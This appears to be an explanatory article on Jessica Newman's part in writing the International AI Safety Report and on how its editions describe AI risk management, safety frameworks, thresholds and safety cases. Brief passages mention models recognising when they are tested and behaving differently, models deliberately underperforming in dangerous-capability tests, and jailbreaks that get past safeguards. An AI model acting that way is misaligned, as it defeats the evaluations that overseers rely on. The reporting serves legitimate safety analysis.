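# Jessica Newman's contribution to the International AI Safety Report

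## How the report is written and what role Newman held

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, coding and analysing images. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first full edition came out in January 2025, after an interim version, and the second in February 2026, after two short updates. Jessica Newman, who works on AI governance and risk management at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the experts who drafted both full editions and the second update.

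### Mandate and editions

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver the report and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the first edition.

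The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to mitigate them. The writers do not recommend policies, a rule that dates from the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They may report that a safety practice exists and how good the evidence for it is, but may not tell a government to require it. The same procedures require them to state where experts agree, where they disagree and why, and to acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite. They may use work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly.

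The interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and had 75 contributing experts (Bengio, 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The first full edition, published ahead of a summit in Paris, had 96. The writers stopped work on it on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which did significantly better than any previous model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished.

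Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added Key Updates, short reports on one group of developments, because a yearly report was too slow. The first, an October supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The *Second Key Update*, published a month later, covered technical safeguards and risk management, the continuing work of identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks and assigning responsibility for them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The second full edition, narrower in scope than the first, followed on 3 February 2026. Its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), gave the number of experts as over 100 and mentioned a summit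 in India later that month.

### Who drafts, who comments and who decides

Bengio, as Chair, appoints the writers. The secretariat handles the administrative side of recruiting and can advise on whom to pick, but the 2024 procedures give him the final say.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computer science institute. Three chapter leads worked under them, presumably one for each of the report's three chapters, although the contributor list does not pair names with chapters. Four core writers came next, followed by a writing group of 24 people that included Newman. The list does not show how the core writers' job differed from the writing group's, but their title suggests they did more of the drafting.

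The text then goes through the following steps:

1. The team writes early drafts, and outside specialists in each subject review them.
2. A consolidated draft goes to three sets of readers: the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations.
3. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

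Governments contribute to the report through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also works on AI policy, each nominated a member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel for the January 2025 report but is missing from the 2026 list. Panel members comment on drafts but do not write the report. In 2026 they gave "technical feedback only" and did not endorse any regulatory approach. Their role also includes promoting the findings in their own countries after publication, according to the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

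The senior advisers are established researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Under the 2024 procedures, they should give the writers direction, advice and support. This role is more closely involved in the drafting than the panel's, but the advisers, like the panel, are separate from the writing group.

Companies took part only as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first edition, which assessed the kind of product they sell. The UK government nonetheless maintains that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. That claim is more plausible if it means that no reviewer could insist on a change, since the writers considered all feedback and "included it where needed".

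Both full editions say that the independent experts writing the report collectively had full discretion over its content. The UK government's procedures, however, give the Chair final authority over scope, membership and content, including the final wording. These statements are consistent if the experts' discretion means freedom from outside interference, and Bengio, as Chair, makes the final decisions within the team. The government wrote the procedures only for the interim and first full reports, so they do not strictly govern the 2026 edition, but Bengio still had "ultimate responsibility" for that one. An individual member of the writing group could propose and argue for text but could not make the final decision on it.

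The procedures also gave writers no formal way to dissent. If the panel could not agree, the Chair decided, and only panel members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The January 2025 edition says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but it does not name who disagreed about what. So the lack of a recorded objection from Newman is not evidence that Newman agreed with everything in the text.

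### Newman's posts

All three documents that list Newman give only "University of California, Berkeley" as an affiliation. Newman worked there at the AI Security Initiative, a research programme on AI risk management within Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The Center was founded in 2015 and the Initiative in 2019. The Initiative's staff study how to anticipate, measure and evaluate the risks of AI, write guidance for developers and policymakers, and take part in standards bodies. A March 2024 speaker biography in the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024) describes Newman as the Initiative's Director and as Co-Director of the AI Policy Hub, another Berkeley programme, which supports interdisciplinary research on AI policy.

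Newman has also worked with governments and standards bodies. *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Newman as a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability and of a working group at IEEE, the engineers' association, on how organisations should govern AI. Policymakers at the White House science office and in the California legislature have consulted Newman. An older OECD profile, *Jessica Cussins*, which uses an earlier form of Newman's name, also lists an OECD group on AI incidents. Before and during the Berkeley work, Newman was an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and a research adviser to The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Newman has a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. This background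 is in governance and accountability rather than in building or testing models.

Nada Madkour most likely succeeded Newman as Director of the Initiative during 2026, though the sources conflict. The CNAS biography still listed Newman as Director in August 2026, and so does Tech Policy Press' undated author page, *Jessica Newman*. But UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)* advertised the job early that year, with applications to be reviewed from 17 March. Tech Policy Press' *Nada Madkour* described Madkour as a non-resident research fellow at the Initiative in August 2025, and by August 2026 Madkour's personal profile, *Nada Madkour*, gave the title of Director. An incumbent's own profile is better evidence than a biography on another organisation's site, which may be out of date, and the vacancy is consistent with a change of Director. Neither the job notice nor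 Madkour's profile gives a handover date or Newman's next post, and the only firm date for Newman's Co-Director title at the AI Policy Hub is March 2024.

### What the contributor lists show

Each of the five documents opens with a full list of contributors.

| Document | Date | Size of writing group | Newman listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 16, counting the lead writer | No |
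| First full report | January 2025 | 28 | Yes |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 16 | No |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 11 | Yes |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 24, besides chapter leads and core writers | Yes |

In the two documents without Newman in the writing group, the name does not appear among the senior advisers or in the acknowledgements either.

Newman's absence from the interim report's writing group means little, because Bengio kept all the existing writers for the full report and added 13 people, including Newman. The interim report already had a section on risk management and safety engineering before she joined.

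The two Key Updates are more informative, because they came out a month apart and their writing groups overlap heavily. Nine people worked on both. Seven of them became the chapter leads and core writers of the 2026 report, and the other two were its interim leads, so these nine were the standing team. Another seven people worked only on the first update, which covered capabilities and risks. Only Newman and Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined for the second. That update has two main parts, one on technical methods for making models reliable and preventing misuse, and the other on institutional measures, including companies' safety policies, standards and government rules. Casper is publicly known to have had a technical role in the 2026 report.

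### Who wrote which section

The contributor lists do not assign sections to people, but other sources show that at least some sections had a recognisable lead. Ali's university news item, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, credits Sayash Kapoor of Princeton with leading the 2025 section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The episode notes for The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) describe Casper as the person who "authored the section on technical safeguards".

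No source found so far credits Newman with leading a section of the report. Newman's CNAS biography describes publications, advisory posts and earlier jobs in some detail but doesn't mention the Safety Report, and neither does the short author page at Tech Policy Press. Newman may still have led a section, since many of the other writers may have led sections that no press office mentioned. The Center's website or a recorded talk could settle the question.

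Newman's connection to the passages on risk management is therefore inferred from Newman's expertise and from the update Newman joined. The inference is fairly good for the November 2025 update. Newman ran a programme on AI risk management and, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, co-wrote Berkeley's risk management guidance for general-purpose AI. Newman joined for an update on safeguards and risk management, alongside a colleague who covers the technical side, and so probably came to work on the institutional side. But nine other people worked on that update, and any of them could have drafted those passages. The inference is weaker for the two full editions, because their writing groups were far larger and both reports cover other subjects to which someone with Newman's background could equally have contributed, such as the difficulties AI poses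 for policymakers.

Even a confirmed credit for a section would not make its text a statement of Newman's opinions. The interim report, the January 2025 edition and the *First Key Update* all carry a disclaimer that the report "does not represent the views" of Bengio, any single writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. From the *Second Key Update* onwards, the wording is "does not necessarily represent", with no explanation for the change. The newer wording allows that a writer may well hold a view expressed in the report, but readers can't tell which writer or which view. Newman's opinions can therefore be safely taken only from what Newman has published elsewhere.

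## What the reports say about managing AI risks

The three documents that Newman helped write take broadly the same position on managing AI risks. General-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to test it completely, and no safeguard is reliable on its own. Managing its risks therefore takes several kinds of assessment and several layers of protection, from the first design decisions until well after release. They also say that the evidence for these practices is thin. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management efforts as "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used". A year later, they still found only limited evidence of how well these efforts work in the real world.

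The case for going ahead anyway rests on layering safeguards, or "defence in depth". Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, but together they cut the risk of infection substantially. Similarly, a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse after release. This works best if the layers fail for different reasons. Bengio's November 2025 update cites research showing that attackers can still get through several layers if they design an attack to break each one. Layering works better against accidents and deliberate misuse than against systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, where there is no single harmful event to block.

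### The stages of risk management

The 2026 report treats risk management as a cycle with four parts:

- Identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. Developers map how an attacker might misuse a model (threat modelling), work from published lists of risks, and consult specialists and the communities a system affects.
- Analysis and evaluation means working out how large a risk is and comparing it with a limit on what is acceptable.
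- Mitigation means choosing and applying controls, such as vetting users or releasing a model in steps.
- Governance means deciding who is responsible for each of these tasks, documenting the results, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The writers put it at the centre of the cycle because the other three parts depend on it.

The 2025 edition had five stages because it separated measuring a risk from judging whether the risk was acceptable. The 2026 edition merged the two, which makes little practical difference. The examples changed more. The 2025 edition illustrated many methods with examples from oil companies, banks and railways, while the 2026 edition mostly used examples from AI, including the companies' own policies. Methods that had largely been proposals borrowed from other industries had come into some use by then, though this does not show that they work.

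The 2025 text includes advice, such as that policymakers "should seek more evidence from real-world applications". The tone changed in both later documents, which restate the rule against policy recommendations and call their discussion of risk management descriptive.

Most assessment consists of testing existing models. Bengio's 2025 International AI Safety Report sorts the methods into four layers. Model testing gives the model fixed questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses. Field testing examines realistic use and includes "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Long-term impact assessment follows the effects on people and society. According to the report, all four are necessary, but even together they cannot show for certain how likely or severe a harm will be.

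Fixed tests always differ from real use to some degree, and a model may have seen the questions during training. A red team may find no problems even when some exist. Developers' own testing, for example, missed many "jailbreaks", inputs that get a chatbot to answer requests its makers trained it to refuse. Some companies gave outside testers only a few days with a new model. The 2026 report raises a further concern that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

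The 2025 edition also criticises a "build-then-test" culture in AI. In other safety-critical industries, engineers analyse the causes and consequences of possible failures before they finish a design. Some nuclear regulators also require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set figure, so that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable. AI has no equivalent, partly because nobody can yet estimate most of the probabilities.

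### How a Frontier AI Safety Framework works

AI companies have mostly set their own limits, in documents that the reports call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Each one describes how a company will test and safeguard its most capable models. Sixteen developers promised to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bengio's November update lists the common elements, which fit together as follows:

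1. The company evaluates the model, trying to draw out its full abilities in a few dangerous areas so as not to underestimate them.
2. It compares the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that it set in advance.
3. If the model reaches a threshold, the company strengthens its security, above all to stop anyone stealing the model's weights. These are the numbers that determine its output, and a thief who had them could run the model without the company's safeguards.
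4. It also applies other mitigations, from restricting access to delaying release or pausing development.

An "if-then commitment" links a threshold to a response. Some companies also set earlier warning thresholds. Google DeepMind, for instance, has alert thresholds below its critical levels, which should give it time to prepare. After adding safeguards, companies commonly assess the remaining risk.

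The frameworks differ most in what happens at the top of the scale, as these examples from Bengio and colleagues show.

| Company | Highest level defined | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical": unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet the required standard |
| Meta | "Critical" | Stop development |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3: substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse; higher levels not yet defined | Meet a set standard for deployment, security or both |
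| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public release without appropriate mitigation |
| Nvidia | Model risk score of 5 | Detailed risk assessment, approved by an independent committee such as the company's ethics committee |

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than double the number at the start of the year. This figure counts documents, not the protections companies have put in place. Besides the five in the table, the companies were Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The 2026 report says that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025, but its own references date those of Magic and Naver to 2024, so the update's wording is safer.

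Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. A few also cover other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale (Nvidia) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere). Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent get less attention, although such images are already causing documented harm.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. The 2026 report describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in the month the report came out. Critics cited that decision in a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The report's general description of if-then commitments still holds, but its account of Anthropic's policy is out of date.

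### Thresholds that do not measure harm

The most serious weakness identified in Bengio's update is that many frameworks don't explicitly connect their capability thresholds to risk. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on who uses the model, what else they would need, and how much damage would follow. When a framework leaves this connection out, outsiders have to infer the company's limits on risk from a decision to restrict access or delay a release, because the company has not stated how much harm it would accept or shown measurements of it.

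Capability thresholds have the advantage that a company can observe a capability, and to some extent measure it, before anyone is hurt, as Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out. A threshold can instead be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and known early. But it is a poor guide to risk, and it misses the ability that newer models gain from extra computation while they answer. A third option is to estimate the risk directly, which would measure what matters but requires evidence that nobody has yet.

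Magic and xAI set numerical thresholds based on test scores. This differs from the nuclear regulators' approach because test scores measure a model's capability, not the probability that someone will use it to cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power. There was also no established way for anyone to check, before a model's release, its developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

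### Safety cases and whether they suit AI

A safety case lets others check such a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer identifies the hazards and explains how each could lead to harm and why the safeguards are good enough. Developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software already have to produce safety cases. According to Bengio's 2025 account, their main advantage is that the developer, who knows the product best, bears the burden of proof, while an outside reviewer can still challenge the argument.

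Bengio's November update says that the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI "remains contested" but does not explain the dispute. Most of the relevant arguments are in the 2025 edition. A safety case may leave out important threats, and a regulator needs considerable expertise to notice. A deeper problem is that people use these systems for tasks the developer never anticipated, and developers cannot yet explain why a model gives a particular output. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can describe the conditions in which the aircraft will fly and knows how its parts work.

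A supporter could reply that a safety case can make a narrow claim. A developer might show that a model is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, which does not require a full account of its inner workings. The 2025 report also mentions having outside experts write an opposing "risk case" to catch omissions. The reply is good for weak models but becomes less convincing as models improve, because the developer then has to show that its safeguards will hold. That is harder to prove, since attackers keep adapting.

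The editions also classify safety cases differently, as mitigations in 2025 and as methods of analysis in 2026. The 2026 classification fits better, because a safety case is a written argument and does not itself make a model safer. Several leading developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now refer to safety cases or similar analyses in their frameworks, but the industry as a whole uses them inconsistently.

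### Whether companies do what they describe

Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025) is relevant to how far outsiders can rely on what companies publish. It is an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that described their own risk management under a voluntary reporting scheme set up by the G7 group of large economies. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement. But according to Bengio's update, few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they had documented matched real-world outcomes. Because these organisations had volunteered to report, developers in general are probably no more open.

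The second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, compared companies' earlier promises to the US government with what they did. Companies did best on measures to show where content came from, such as watermarks on AI-generated images, and worst on securing model weights. Part of the gap may exist because anyone can look for a watermark, while companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. The weakest result is still concerning because weight security is one of the four main elements of a safety framework.

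Neither study tested whether companies follow their current frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of this, because most frameworks were new, public information was scarce and no standardised external audit existed. Outside assessors have since gained more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Both companies can still redact some material before publication, and each negotiated its own terms, so these arrangements are not a standardised audit.

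In the European Union, law now backs up some of the voluntary measures. The 2026 report describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most advanced models, it covers evaluations, risk mitigation, security and the reporting of serious incidents. The report says it is too early to know what effect such rules will have. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

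### One decision followed through the stages

In the November update, Bengio describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The case shows that the companies' safety frameworks can lead them to add safeguards even when they lack the evidence to tell whether a model would provide that help.

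Identifying the risk was the easiest part, because all three frameworks already listed biological weapons as a danger. The companies therefore knew what to look for before they had the results. The main worry was that a model might meaningfully help someone who wanted to cause harm but lacked the skills.

The analysis was less conclusive, since "could not rule out" is a much weaker finding than "can". The companies tested whether their models had relevant knowledge and skills, which left a large gap between answering questions well and enabling a person to carry out a difficult project. Uplift studies are meant to narrow this gap, but researchers have trouble recreating realistic conditions and choosing what to measure. No one had good evidence on how skilled the likely attackers were either, although the 2025 edition identifies such evidence as necessary for managing misuse.

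The companies then had to judge whether the risk was acceptable without knowing its size. They applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence in the reports that the frameworks affect behaviour, because the companies accepted extra costs to guard against a risk they hadn't confirmed. It doesn't show that they chose the right threshold, or how much remaining risk they would accept.

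The reported mitigations are tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The evidence on how well such measures work is mixed. According to the update, skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. That figure covers attacks in general, and a company may well have stronger protection against attempts to get help with biological weapons. Controls outside the model, such as checks on who can buy the materials for these weapons, add protection that does not depend on the AI company.

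Outsiders had the least visibility into governance. Each company tested its own model, interpreted the results, decided that release was acceptable, and then published an account of the model. No independent body had to approve the decision. Without systematic incident reporting, it would also be hard to learn afterwards whether the safeguards had stopped anyone. The absence of an attack could mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried, or that the model would not have been much help.

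### Where the reports cite Newman's work

Bengio and colleagues cite *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour, Newman and two others at Berkeley, for the claim that thresholds for general-purpose AI combine several factors, including a model's capabilities, impact and reach. They cite the same paper for the claim that analysts have questioned how robust the companies' thresholds are. The 2026 report also cites the Berkeley standards profile that Newman co-wrote, as an example of a risk management framework made specifically for general-purpose AI.

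In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other writers cite *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) for the point that some evaluations test a model only in English and from a Western viewpoint, even when the model is meant to work in many languages. The paper's 18 authors include a "J. Newman", presumably Jessica Newman.

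Newman's name does not appear in the references of Bengio's *Second Key Update*, the document most closely tied to Newman's expertise. The references shorten long author lists, so a paper Newman co-wrote could be listed without Newman's name. One of the shortened entries is *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which the update cites on the lack of evidence about how safeguards perform in practice. The count of 12 companies, the finding about implicit thresholds and the two studies of company behaviour all come from other people's work.

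The citations show that the 2026 writers drew on Newman's published work when they described thresholds and their weaknesses. The citations are weak evidence of who drafted what, because the reports often cite members of their own team. For example, Rishi Bommasani, in the writing group for both full editions, co-wrote the study of White House commitments, and Ben Bucknall, a chapter lead in 2026, co-wrote a comparison of safety frameworks that the report uses.

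## Newman's own positions and how they compare with the report

Newman has not commented on the Safety Report or its findings in any article or interview found so far. This section therefore draws Newman's views on managing AI risks from two pieces that Newman published alone in January 2023, before the Safety Report existed, and from several later papers with colleagues. The solo pieces are the clearest evidence of what Newman personally thinks, but they are also the oldest.

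### A taxonomy built on the NIST framework

Both early pieces build on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Congress requested in 2020 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued on 26 January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Govern" sets up an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" identifies a system's context and possible effects, "measure" assesses them, and "manage" covers the decisions that follow. Each function has numbered subcategories with more specific tasks. NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, in short, reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

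In *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Newman (2023) pointed out that NIST had not explained how these characteristics relate to the rest of the framework. An organisation that wanted a fair system still had to work out which tasks that involved and when to do them. To help with this, Newman wrote *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, which Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the same day. According to Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, Newman drew on research papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop in July 2022.

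The taxonomy breaks the seven characteristics into 150 properties of trustworthiness, which are specific qualities of a system or its use that a team can ask about and check. Newman matched each property to the stages of an AI system's life where it is likely to matter most, and to the NIST subcategories with tools for addressing it. Someone working on accessibility, for example, can go straight to the relevant subcategories without reading the whole framework.

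Newman included the ability to opt out, among other issues, because NIST had made it less explicit. A team would have to ask whether people can refuse to have the system used on them, and what happens to those who do. A team that asks this during design can plan for a human alternative, which it may not have the staff to provide if it waits until after launch. A list of 150 properties helps teams spot omissions like this, but it is less useful when two properties conflict, as when detailed records make a system more accountable but less private.

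In the article, Newman argued that governance has to come first, because technical testing is neither possible nor sufficient without an organisation that can act on it. Newman also argued that:

- organisations should assess effects at every level, from individuals to the planet;
- all AI systems benefit from risk management, including those that nobody has labelled high-risk;
- better documentation would prepare companies for outside audits.

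The 2026 Safety Report also puts governance at the centre of risk management. This matches Newman's position, but NIST's diagram placed it there three years earlier, so the match isn't evidence that Newman wrote the passage.

### The Berkeley profile and the case for binding standards

NIST wrote its framework for any organisation and any kind of AI. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Anthony Barrett, Newman, Brandie Nonnecke, Nada Madkour, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Murphy, Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman adapted it for the developers of the largest general-purpose models. They follow NIST's four functions but mark nine steps as the minimum they expect of a developer. Version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025, appears to be the latest.

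A developer first identifies how people could foreseeably use, misuse or abuse a model, and whether the results could be severe or catastrophic. It then sets limits on the risk it will tolerate. Next, it has people attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, tracks important risks even if it can't yet measure them, applies controls such as independent audits and staged release, and reports what it found. It should review all of this before each major decision to continue, including decisions about large investments in a new model. Another step assigns responsibility for each risk to whoever has substantially better information or ability to deal with it than others in the supply chain. For many risks, that will be the company that trained the model.

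Barrett and colleagues pay particular attention to correlated failures. If hospitals, banks and employers all build on the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them. The same applies to bias, which the profile lists among the factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic. Version 1.1 also has more on models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities. It still listed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as a subject for later. Madkour, Newman, Raman, Jackson, Murphy and Charlotte Yuan gave them a separate 67-page profile in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

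The profile is voluntary, but Newman has supported making such standards mandatory. In a brief described in CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman urged US and EU policymakers to require developers of advanced AI to follow appropriate risk management standards. The Berkeley team repeated the call in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, adding that the standards should include criteria for unacceptable risk and that regulators need the authority and resources to enforce them.

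### Open problems instead of recommendations

Newman also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which came out in February 2026, the same month as the second full Safety Report. It lists unsolved problems and deliberately proposes no solutions. Its 29 authors include four members of the 2026 report's writing team: Newman, Stephen Casper, Patricia Paskov and Malcolm Murray, who was a chapter lead. According to a note on the first page, being an author does not necessarily mean endorsing everything in the paper, so it is weaker evidence of Newman's opinions than the Berkeley profile.

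Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They named the people best placed to work on each problem and sorted the problems into three types:

| Type of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Experts lack a scientific or technical consensus | How to give outside assessors deep access to a model without exposing it to theft or misuse |
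| AI does not fit established risk management methods | When a safety case is suitable for such unpredictable technology |
| Organisations have not put agreed practices into effect | How to oversee decisions to use a new model inside the company before its public release |

The classification is useful because the remedies differ. More research could settle a scientific question, but it won't help much if companies already know what to do and have little reason to do it. The third example is a serious gap because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they make that decision.

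### How many kinds of risk to cover

The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped all four to focus on "emerging risks", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Newman's taxonomy covers fairness and privacy, and the 2023 article also includes environmental effects.

There is a good case for the narrower scope, because a careful review of the evidence can add most at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest. The United Nations has also set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement its work. They still covered more social effects than "emerging risks" might suggest. The 2026 edition has sections on jobs and human autonomy, and covers sexual images made without consent.

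The case for a broad scope is that the most likely harms may come from ordinary use. In a November 2024 draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour, Murphy, Jackson and Newman (2025) treated only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities as potentially intolerable. After a virtual workshop that December and comments by email, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, which can build up as organisations adopt AI for important decisions. They warned that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities could draw attention away from current hazards. They were criticising company frameworks, not the 2026 report, which appeared a year later. Their own scope also had limits, since it left out environmental risks.

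A stronger argument for breadth is that measures against one risk can worsen another. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, but cultural biases affect what such filters remove. Monitoring how people use a model can reveal harm after release, but it raises unresolved privacy questions. A government considering these safeguards needs to know their drawbacks, and it may miss them if it reads about safety in one report and about privacy and bias in another.

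The difference is mostly one of purpose. Bengio and colleagues left the four subjects to others without claiming that those subjects matter less, and a person can help write a specialised report while holding a broad view of AI risk. Whether the division works depends on whether the UN panel covers these subjects in comparable depth and whether officials read both reports. If safeguards against emerging risks often harm privacy or fairness, splitting the subjects between two reports is a poor arrangement, however good each report is.

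### Whether to describe practices or prescribe them

Newman has worked on documents that take very different approaches to giving advice.

| Document | Main readers | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026 | Policymakers | Reviews the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Developers, regulators, researchers | Lists problems and who should work on them |
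| Newman's taxonomy | Teams building or using AI | Gives them properties to consider at each stage |
| Barrett and colleagues | Developers of large models | Sets minimum expectations |
| Raman and colleagues | Developers and governments | Recommends how to set limits on risk |
| Brief by Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman | US and EU policymakers | Urges them to make standards compulsory |

The best argument for only describing practices is that the evidence for them is thin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts can help by stating clearly what they know and don't know. If they also told governments what to do, they would have to make political choices about cost and acceptable risk, which they have no special authority to make. Governments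 that disagree about regulation can also use a descriptive report more easily.

However, developers have to decide now whether to release their models, with or without good evidence. If experts hold back, developers will decide alone. Raman and colleagues therefore call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because the aim is to prevent severe harm. Barrett and colleagues add a commercial argument that a careful developer can compete without cutting corners if good practices become normal across the industry. That argument is more convincing for compulsory standards, since competitors can ignore voluntary ones.

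These positions are compatible. Someone can believe that the evidence for a practice is weak and still want governments to require it, if the harm it might prevent is severe and the practice is fairly cheap. Ziosi and colleagues treat the two kinds of work as complementary. They cite the 2026 Safety Report as a summary of existing consensus and list it alongside technical guidance, independent proposals and regional rules. Newman's work on the Safety Report is therefore not evidence that Newman has stopped supporting binding standards.

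Evidence that the recommended practices reduce harm would make the choice easier. The Berkeley team has applied its guidance retrospectively to existing models, which can show whether a developer could follow the guidance but not whether following it would prevent harm. A better test would compare developers that follow such guidance with those that don't, to see which find more problems before release and have fewer serious incidents afterwards. This evidence will take years to collect because there are so few leading developers and the worst incidents are rare. Until then, the case for prescribing practices must rest mainly on precaution.

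### Whether company thresholds are good enough

The documents agree most closely on the weaknesses of the capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. Bengio's *Second Key Update* had already found that many company frameworks don't connect these thresholds to risk. Ziosi and colleagues show how much this differs from practice in other industries. The US aviation regulator sets the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

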